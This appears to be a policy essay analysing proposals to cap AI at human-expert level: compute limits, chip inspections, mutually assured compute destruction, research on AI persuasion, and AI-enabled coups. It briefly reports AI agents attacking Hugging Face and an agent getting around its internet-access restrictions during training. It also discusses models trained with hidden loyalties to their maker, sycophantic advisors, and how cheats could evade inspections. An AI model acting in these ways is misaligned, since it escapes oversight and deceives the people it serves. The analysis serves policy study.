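Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations a second. MIRI's team would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, monitor any training above 10²², and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The company in the example would use about 3% of Aguirre's training limit but would reach MIRI's on the third day. The two training limits differ a thousandfold because Aguirre wants to keep powerful tools, while MIRI's team wants to stop AI from becoming more capable.

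Neither number corresponds to human level, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train an AI as good as human experts. The number also falls every year as researchers find better methods. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a fixed limit will permit what takes ten times as much compute today after

t = ln 10 / ln g years

Estimates of g vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that methods for the first and largest stage of training improve threefold a year. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold for the whole process, and in 2026 Ho estimated tenfold. The table adds hypothetical rates of sixfold and sixtyfold. The latter might apply if AIs were doing most of the research.

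| Yearly improvement in methods | Time for a fixed limit to become ten times looser |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | about 7 months |

Compute limits might last longer than the table suggests, because some methods help only developers with a lot of compute. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that methods for the first stage of training improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At the slower rate, a fixed limit would take almost six years to become ten times looser.

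Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the efficiency of methods and T is training compute. If governments froze T, better methods would raise capability only until A reached T. Capability would then stay at T², so a compute limit would hold indefinitely. The real world probably lies somewhere between this example and the table.

Governments could also keep lowering the limit, but not forever. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, training that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²² in ten years. A single H100 running at full capacity could do that in about six and a half months. Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that once the hardware in a university laboratory can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states will work, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines.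 He thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but that stopping it entirely might require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of economic growth.

In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a critic said the plan does too little to prevent the discovery of a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence. The critic would make it a crime to share advanced research with anyone who lacks security clearance, and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A Plan A author replied that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme, both governments would learn of the discovery, and either could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing.

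Plan A tries to reduce this danger by having governments slow the development of new methods and raise the ceiling mainly by allowing more hardware. A method that needs an enormous data centre is of little use to a small secret project. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, so an efficient method would reach every secret project as soon as someone found it.

### Plan A's inspections

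Enforcement in Plan A begins with chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and almost all of these are in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. The US and Chinese governments would order the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check.

They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The authors expect this search to find 98.5% of chips. Owners would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country could monitor what the other was doing. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at several billion dollars for the first devices,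 then perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish what happens in their research data centres, so that others could watch continuously. He thinks monthly visits from an auditor would be riskier, because a company could start breaking the rules as soon as the auditor left and have a month before the next visit. If superintelligence were two months away, that month would be half the remaining time.

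The paper assumes that China, or the United States, will cheat as much as it can. In one branch of the story, the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. Its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. According to the paper, even a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade, mainly because of this shortage of compute.

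Kokotajlo argues that people who fear covert projects should fear the present race even more. If a project with very little compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. If the largest companies would need years, a covert project would need much longer. So an agreement is hardest to enforce when going without one is most dangerous. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not make one easier to enforce.

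The authors' own assumptions allow a rough check on their estimate of a decade. According to Forethought, they estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the rule also works in reverse, a project with 1.5% of the compute would take about 19 times as long. An explosion that would take a year with all of the compute would take the covert project about 19 years, which fits the estimate. However, one that would take two months with all of the compute would take the covert project only about three years.

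The two-month figure assumes a project already has top-expert-dominating AI, which a covert project would first have to build or steal. If it stole such a model at the beginning of Plan A's five-year pause and had enough chips to use it well, it might reach superintelligence before the pause ended. The rule may not apply to such a small project, but the calculation suggests that inspectors would have to guard the models as carefully as the chips.

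### What inspectors could miss

Finding 98.5% of the world's chips could still leave much more than 1.5% of one country's chips missing. In Forethought's figures for Plan A's world, China has about 8% of all compute before the deal. If the missing 1.5% were all Chinese, China would be hiding almost a fifth of its compute.

Smuggling makes that more plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and more than the covert project in Plan A's story has. That many H100s, gathered in one place and run at full capacity, would reach Aguirre's training limit in about two and a half weeks.

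Smuggled chips could prevent an agreement even if nobody was using them to cheat. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses, and by the 2030s they will be old, but Kokotajlo notes that China can prove it is complying only if its own government knows where the chips are. He favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them, since weak enforcement pushes chips into places where neither government can find them.

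Inspectors would also see less of what licensed data centres do for customers. Kokotajlo wants customers' conversations with the models to stay private, as most users would. A company could exploit this by posing as its own customer and asking an expert-level model to design the next model. Inspectors could still see the research compute it needed to test the designs, but they would have a harder time detecting research that consisted mostly of reasoning.

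Even with good monitoring, people have to decide what the evidence means. Suppose a data centre used 3% more electricity than its declared work required. An official would have to decide whether this was a faulty meter or the first sign of a secret training run, perhaps while the company threatened to sue and the other government demanded an answer. When monitoring does reveal cheating, a government may still be unwilling to accuse a powerful company or an important trading partner.

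Inspectors could use millions of the expert-level AI advisors to examine records, but cheats could use as many to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, proposes that AIs everywhere refuse to look for such weaknesses. He concedes that this would be tricky because the people who strengthen the system also have to study its weaknesses.

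### Dry tinder

Davidson's main objection is that a pause could make the situation more dangerous if it later collapses. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry wood to study the fire. If the fire then gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have at first.

The longer the limit lasts, the faster an intelligence explosion would be afterwards, mostly because compute keeps growing. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres, so the world has about 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. Plan A's rule is that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion 5 times as fast, so each hundredfold increase makes it 25 times as fast.

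| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | less than a day |

Software methods that the deal forbids add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods and the participating governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion than when the deal began. Each would have reason to fear that another might go first, and that fear could lead one to break the deal.

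The last row of the table is probably too extreme. Some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. To fit a year's progress into a day, AIs would have to avoid almost every such delay. But even an explosion that took three months would leave governments very little time.

The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would supply the missing compute and could greatly increase the danger. The evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself makes the second case more plausible.

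He proposes the reverse, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, nobody would have a vast stock of unused compute to exploit.

This reduces safety, because making AI more capable with larger models is probably safer than doing it with cleverer software. A developer with plenty of compute can use a large model that reasons in words people can read, while one with less might need a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't interpret. New software would also leak to covert projects more easily than hardware, although developers could limit this risk by favouring methods that work only on a large scale.

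Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but he would begin with software because governments could change their minds more easily. If they found they couldn't trust the new models, they could build more data centres. If they started with hardware and found they couldn't monitor it, they would have to destroy machines that much of the economy depended on. Overall, he remains sympathetic to Plan A.

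### Threatening to destroy the compute

Plan A addresses this problem with a safeguard it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Both would return roughly to where they had started, and neither could use the new compute to race.

Kokotajlo described two ways to do this, and would use both. The first is to build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The second is for the United States to put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and for China to put its own in Canada. If China moved to seize the American sites, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep China from getting them. He thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres outside Washington. Other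 countries could host the data centres if Mongolia and Canada refused.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A delay of several days in detecting a violation could be fatal if an intelligence explosion took only a week or two. The cheating country might also copy its models and discoveries elsewhere before its rival destroyed the data centres, and so keep its lead. It could prepare to defend the sites with troops, and might already have disabled the shutdown codes. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres.

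A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's compute, and could do little if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

Davidson worries most that a government might be able to carry out the threat but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides hold back for fear of being destroyed in return, but in Plan A, holding back is the wrong response. Suppose China discovered that the United States had secretly started an intelligence explosion. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, and its economy would suffer immediately.

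China might also end up further behind. In Plan A, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and the United States has a ten-to-one advantage in those. If each country destroyed the other's remaining chips, China would have about a tenth as much compute as the United States.

A country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild its data centres, so each side would have to destroy the factories and robots as well. Davidson thinks this would eliminate most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects vastly more pressure against destroying a country's factories.

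Davidson concludes that the United States and China would probably not carry out the threat in full. They would do so only if both were convinced that a fast explosion could lead to an AI takeover, and a new president might not share that conviction. But his argument is weaker if a country considering cheating is unsure what its rival will do. A president who saw a one in three chance of losing most of the economy might still decide not to cheat.

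As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI the power to start an attack on another country's property, which a state that wanted AI only as an advisor could not accept.

### Treaties and company pauses

Undetected cheating was not the main reason the arms-control treaties Alexander cites ended. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Both cases suggest that better monitoring would solve only part of the problem, because a government can also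 leave a treaty openly when its politics change.

When a government left a nuclear treaty, both sides had months or years to respond and could negotiate again, because neither could multiply its arsenal within a week. Under Davidson's assumptions, a country that left an AI agreement in the mid-2030s might reach superintelligence before diplomats could meet. An AI agreement would therefore need to be more reliable than the treaties people use as models for it, or include a way to slow down a country that left.

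AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were much shorter. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

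In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days when something goes wrong, but they are weak evidence that companies would stay at a capability limit for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because of security failures, not because their models had become too capable, and each could decide for itself when to restart.

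Competition makes a voluntary limit less likely to last. In February 2026, according to the news site Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A limit that applied to every company would remove much of this problem within a country, since a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop too. Between countries, this would work only if each government trusted the other's inspections.

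Public opposition could work in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelling a data centre slows the growth of compute without any agreement with China, though it doesn't cap what AI can do.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should have limited its own AI companies before seeking a deal. He told 80,000 Hours that leading AI companies use perhaps half of their compute for research and training, and suggested a law requiring them to use 80% for customers and no more than 20% for research. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. The law would not stop AI at human level, but enforcing it would take little government expertise. Officials would also learn whether they could hold companies to a limit before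 they had to enforce one at the level of top experts.

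## Whether the limit reduces the risk of AI persuasion

If governments managed to hold AI at the level of human experts, presidents, officials and voters might spend years taking advice from systems that most of them could not beat in an argument. Supporters of a cap can hope that this would be tolerable, because an advisor no cleverer than people could not talk them into just anything, whereas a superintelligence might find arguments that nobody could resist. A human-level advisor would be another gifted persuader, like the barristers and salespeople whom people already guard against by getting second opinions and taking time to decide.

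Capping AI's general ability would limit its persuasiveness only if the two rise together. Experiments with recent models suggest that the relationship is weak.

### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. They compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

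The strongest human team had 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

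| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters improved so little after coaching that the change could have been due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person.

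In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, roughly three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. A pound is too little to show whether AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings. The canvassers also had to work by text, though they were raising money for a cause they knew well.

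The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. For both human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

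Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remaining effect that could be due to chance. The researchers also made a new offer of £1 and detected no lasting effect on donations.

### What makes a model persuasive

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to shape how it behaves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which stage matters more for persuasion by having 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues.

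| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Open models that pick the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
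| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The compute figures come from a line fitted to all the models, but among those that companies had already post-trained, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

The researchers had a model write at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, then selected the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

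An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may just get more of them wrong. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

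The loss of accuracy is a particular problem for an advisor, because a minister should want good advice to be persuasive, and in these experiments a persuasive argument was no more likely to be true than a less persuasive one.

### What a capability cap would leave open

A capability cap might keep AI persuasiveness a few points lower by stopping developers from training ever larger models. It would not stop a company from training a permitted model to persuade, or a political party from instructing one to overwhelm voters with facts.

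The cap would also come too late. None of the models in these experiments could do the work of top experts in every profession, yet they were more persuasive than expert persuaders. A rule that banned any system that surpasses the best humans in even one ability would cover them, but governments would have to withdraw models that people already use.

Halting sooner would not solve the problem of AI persuasion either. The treaty drafted by MIRI's team would limit training to 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³, so the treaty would permit training on that scale, though inspectors would monitor it.

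Limiting the AI's role might reduce the risk more than capping its ability at human level. A program that only finds documents has fewer chances to persuade than one that argues for a conclusion. People want an advisor precisely because it can argue and recommend, so the risk of persuasion is a real reason to prefer tools. But this advantage comes from restricting what the AI does, so a general chatbot at today's level would not have it.

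Speed can also make an AI more persuasive. One AI argued no better than a champion debater but won because it could write faster, so a cap on the quality of its thinking would not have removed this advantage.

### From one conversation to years of advice

Participants in these experiments talked to a stranger for 15 minutes, usually about a policy they would never have to decide on. A minister might consult the same advisor every morning for five years, come to trust it, and ask it about subjects she had no opinion on yet.

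Nobody knows whether influence of this kind accumulates. If the 1.9 points that remained after several months added up across conversations, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. If later conversations only repeated arguments the person had already considered, they might add almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research.

A few studies have followed people for longer, though only for days or weeks. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Each day, participants on average felt closer to it, thought it more competent and were more willing to take its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much of the change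 came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions every day.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. The trial compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever its users thought, with neutral and challenging versions. People with the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). However, they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group and showed no loss of intellectual humility.

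That could still matter over several years, because friends and colleagues are the people most likely to notice that someone's opinions have become strange.

People may also get into the habit of agreeing with an AI. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), an AI helped people judge claims better while they used it. The rate at which participants agreed with the AI rose from 23% to 28.5%, while the researchers' measure of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Agreeing is sensible when the AI is right, but some people also adopt its errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and working with it made their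 judgements more biased.

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reported that people's opinions shifted when they wrote with an assistant that favoured one side. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes related research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. It also discusses a study in which Indian authors who wrote with AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. An official who lets an advisor draft her speeches might therefore come to hold views she has never heard anyone argue for.

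If millions of people use similar assistants, their views may grow more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated groups whose members repeatedly consulted a single AI authority that had access to the group's beliefs. The AI repeated the group's own opinions back to its members, which gave those opinions more authority, and in all four simulations the members converged on an extreme view. Because the members were also simulated, this shows how convergence could happen, but not that it has happened. Evidence from real people is mostly about how they write, and people who write alike may not think alike. If views did converge during a reflection period, people might mistake this for agreement they had reached by reasoning.

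### Well-meant advice and partisan advice

Dai thinks that even an AI that was trying to help could unintentionally corrupt people's values. He has warned that AI may learn to satisfy human judges more easily than it learns to be right. Suppose a president asks an AI advisor what rights digital minds should have. Because it was trained to give answers that people find convincing, it gives her a convincing one, and she changes her mind slightly. A year later, she judges its next answer by values that it has already helped to change. She might feel at every step that she was learning, yet after several years hold views that she would once have rejected for good reasons.

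Even an AI no cleverer than people can pose a risk of persuasion if people trust it and have no independent way to check its conclusions, as is often the case in philosophy. A cap at human level would help to the extent that experts could still follow the AI's arguments and object to them.

Some evidence suggests that people do not accept such advice blindly. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. Rejecting arguments that sound bad does not address Dai's worry, which is about wrong arguments that sound good.

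It is also hard to say when a change of values counts as corruption. An advisor that talked Aristotle out of defending slavery would have changed his values, and few people today would object. If people rejected every change that came from an AI, they would lose much of the benefit of asking it about ethics. A better test might be whether people can reach the same conclusion without the AI, or still hold it after hearing the best case against it.

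MacAskill has a narrower worry about partisan advisors that reinforce their users' beliefs. He thinks preventing them is one of the easier safeguards and does not require slowing AI down.

The best evidence on this point is fairly reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who started on opposite sides, those who used the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to drive people further apart.

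This is probably because even a flattering AI mentioned facts and objections that people had missed. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the AI were somewhat more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI much more sycophantic, it reduced disagreement less, but still did not increase it compared with having no AI.

This may not hold for an advisor built to be partisan, because Conlon and Schwardmann's AI had no political loyalty and most of the decisions had little to do with users' identities. They also describe work by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but models made deliberately sycophantic sometimes did. MacAskill's worry therefore seems most serious for advisors that a party or movement trains for its own supporters, which a cap on capability would permit.

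### Remedies that do not depend on the cap

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish exactly what values they train into their AIs. He fears that a slight bias in a popular chatbot could otherwise swing an election without anyone noticing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares such disclosure to the ingredient label on food.

No trial has tested this remedy, but experiments with ordinary labels suggest that warning users does little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain products. Participants chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time even when the researchers labelled those products as sponsored and warned them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of them. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intentions, participants chose a sponsored product only 40.7% of the time,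 perhaps because the chatbot had to push less hard.

Publication might still work, because journalists and rival companies could look for a bias that ordinary users would miss. But a model's persuasiveness also depends on its operator's instructions, and a campaign's instructions to its chatbot could stay secret because Plan A would keep customers' conversations private. Publication also would not expose the problem that worries Dai, because a developer cannot publish an influence it does not know about.

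Plan A would also have many companies offer advisors, so that people could compare them. This would help against a bias that only one company's advisor had, but not against one that all the advisors shared. Three advisors that each gave bad advice on one question in ten would all be wrong together on one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but on one in ten if they always made the same mistakes.

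Today's models seem worryingly alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that, on its task, models agreed with one another several times more than with human readers. Governments that want independent second opinions might have to pay for advisors trained on different material and by different methods.

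A debate between AI advisors can also mislead the people watching. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in Japan, who tended to go along with a persuasive AI after seeing it convince another AI. A company that supplied both AIs could stage such a debate.

Competition could reward flattery too. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered their more sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyed it less. People may want comfort when discussing their personal lives and information when making a decision. If so, flattery should be less of a problem with AIs that advise governments than with the chatbots that voters talk to at home.

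Limits on targeting, which would stop an AI from using what it knows about someone to influence them, look less useful than many people expect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, no method of personalising arguments added more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt no closer to a personalised chatbot than to an ordinary one, although they cite earlier work in which messages matched to people's personalities were more persuasive. Personalisation may even have a benefit, since a mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) suggests that under some conditions, assistants that adapt to each writer can keep writers from all sounding the same. The case for limits would be much stronger if an AI that had known someone for years could use that knowledge better than these systems could, but nobody has tested that.

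There is better evidence for limiting how fast and how much an advisor writes. Holding AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about a third. But participants felt they learned less, and an official who wants a long analysis by noon would not want an advisor limited to 50 words every 90 seconds. Governments could apply the limit to political campaigning but not to research reports. Even then, a campaign could run millions of slow conversations at once, each about as persuasive as one with a coached champion.

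People are very bad at noticing false claims, so a separate automated system could check an advisor's factual claims before a minister read them. It could not check whether the advisor had given the right weight to liberty or equality, or left out an important objection.

People could also deliberate in groups, where someone might raise an objection the advisor missed. How much this protects them may depend on who is in the group. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in a simulation that a neutral AI had more influence on like-minded groups than on mixed ones, perhaps because members of the latter already hear different views from one another. If real groups behave the same way, a cabinet of political allies would need more protection than a randomly chosen citizens' assembly. The group would also have to meet without the AI some of the time, or its members might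 all repeat the same advice.

### Persuasion beyond anything yet measured

A cap could still prevent a form of persuasion that no experiment has tested. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line in 2025 that implies a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a million times as much compute would add only about 9.5 points. But they fitted it to models that were less capable than human experts in most fields and that persuaded people mainly by supplying information. A superintelligence might work in other ways. It could predict what would change a particular president's mind, plan years of conversations with her, and influence her staff at the same time.

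There may be a natural limit to how far anyone can change another person's mind, and people can always stop listening. If that limit is low, a superintelligence would be little more persuasive in text than current AI. If it is high, people might discover this only after they had lost the ability to object, so it would not be safe to find out by building a superintelligence and testing it on a government.

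A pause at human level would also give researchers time for the long-term studies they lack on how AI advisors affect decisions. A government could randomly assign some departments to one advisor, some to another and some to none, then have independent panels compare their decisions after several years. At the present pace of development, the advisors would be obsolete before such a trial ended, but under a cap they would still be in use, so officials could change or withdraw the ones that had misled people.

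## Whether the limit reduces the concentration of power

A president who wants to ignore a lost election needs many people to help. Soldiers must surround the parliament, officials must run the ministries, and engineers must keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could make their help unnecessary in two ways. A superintelligence might design weapons and plans so far beyond anyone else's that resistance would be hopeless. Alternatively, human-level AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers, so it would hardly matter if they refused.

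While it held, a human-level cap would protect people from superintelligence but not from being replaced, because it would permit AI that can do the work of human experts. Replacing soldiers would also take drones and robots, which a limit on intelligence does not restrict.

### What a coup would need from AI

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that is better than top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Capping each ability separately at human level would forbid that AI, but some of the routes to a coup they describe would work with less capable systems.

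One way to concentrate power is to build an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. A head of state might order the army to program its new drones to take commands from the president's office, even if this were illegal. The drones would follow an order to fire on a crowd that some human soldiers would refuse. A drone that guards a building needs roughly the skill of an ordinary soldier, so the cap would do very little to prevent this. AI could also do the jobs of people who went on strike against the new government.

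Limiting AI to an advisory role would do more, because the leader would still need people to make the arrests, and those people could refuse. But the rule would have to specify how many people must be involved, because one loyal officer who approved the targets for ten thousand drones would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision.

An advisor that never acts can also help a ruler govern with fewer people. Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 50 million adults, and reading each person's messages takes ten minutes a day. It would need about a million full-time readers (50 million × 10 minutes ÷ 480 minutes in a working day), and some of them would object or talk to journalists. An AI could read everything and give the president a list of names without breaking a rule that it only give advice.

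AI could also secretly serve someone other than its owner. The head of an AI company might have staff train a model that worked normally for every ministry that bought it, but took the company's side in a crisis. The model would not need exceptional ability, since human spies of ordinary ability have kept such secrets for years. A plotter has to recruit human spies one at a time, and any of them might confess, but a company that trains this loyalty into a model once will have it in every copy.

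The cap would help somewhat against hidden loyalties, because inspectors would be more likely to detect them in a human-level model than in a superintelligence. Confining the model to advice would stop it from switching off an air-defence system itself during a coup, but the model could still leave a warning out of the defence minister's briefing.

The cap helps most when a few people keep the best AI for themselves. According to Davidson and colleagues, senior officials in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities and use them to build power until they could stage a coup. If no AI anywhere were better than the best human experts, these officials would gain less from exclusive access. They might still have a million copies of an expert strategist while everyone else had none, so governments would also need rules on how many copies can run and who can use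 them. Limiting AI to an advisory role would achieve little here, because an advisor can still plan battles, design weapons and write attack software for people to use.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt every supplier. These safeguards would be useful with or without a cap. A cap might give governments more time to adopt them, but ministries and armies could start using human-level AI in the meantime.

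### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually while every law remained in force. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. Companies pay wages because they need workers. States have reason to educate people and listen to them because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

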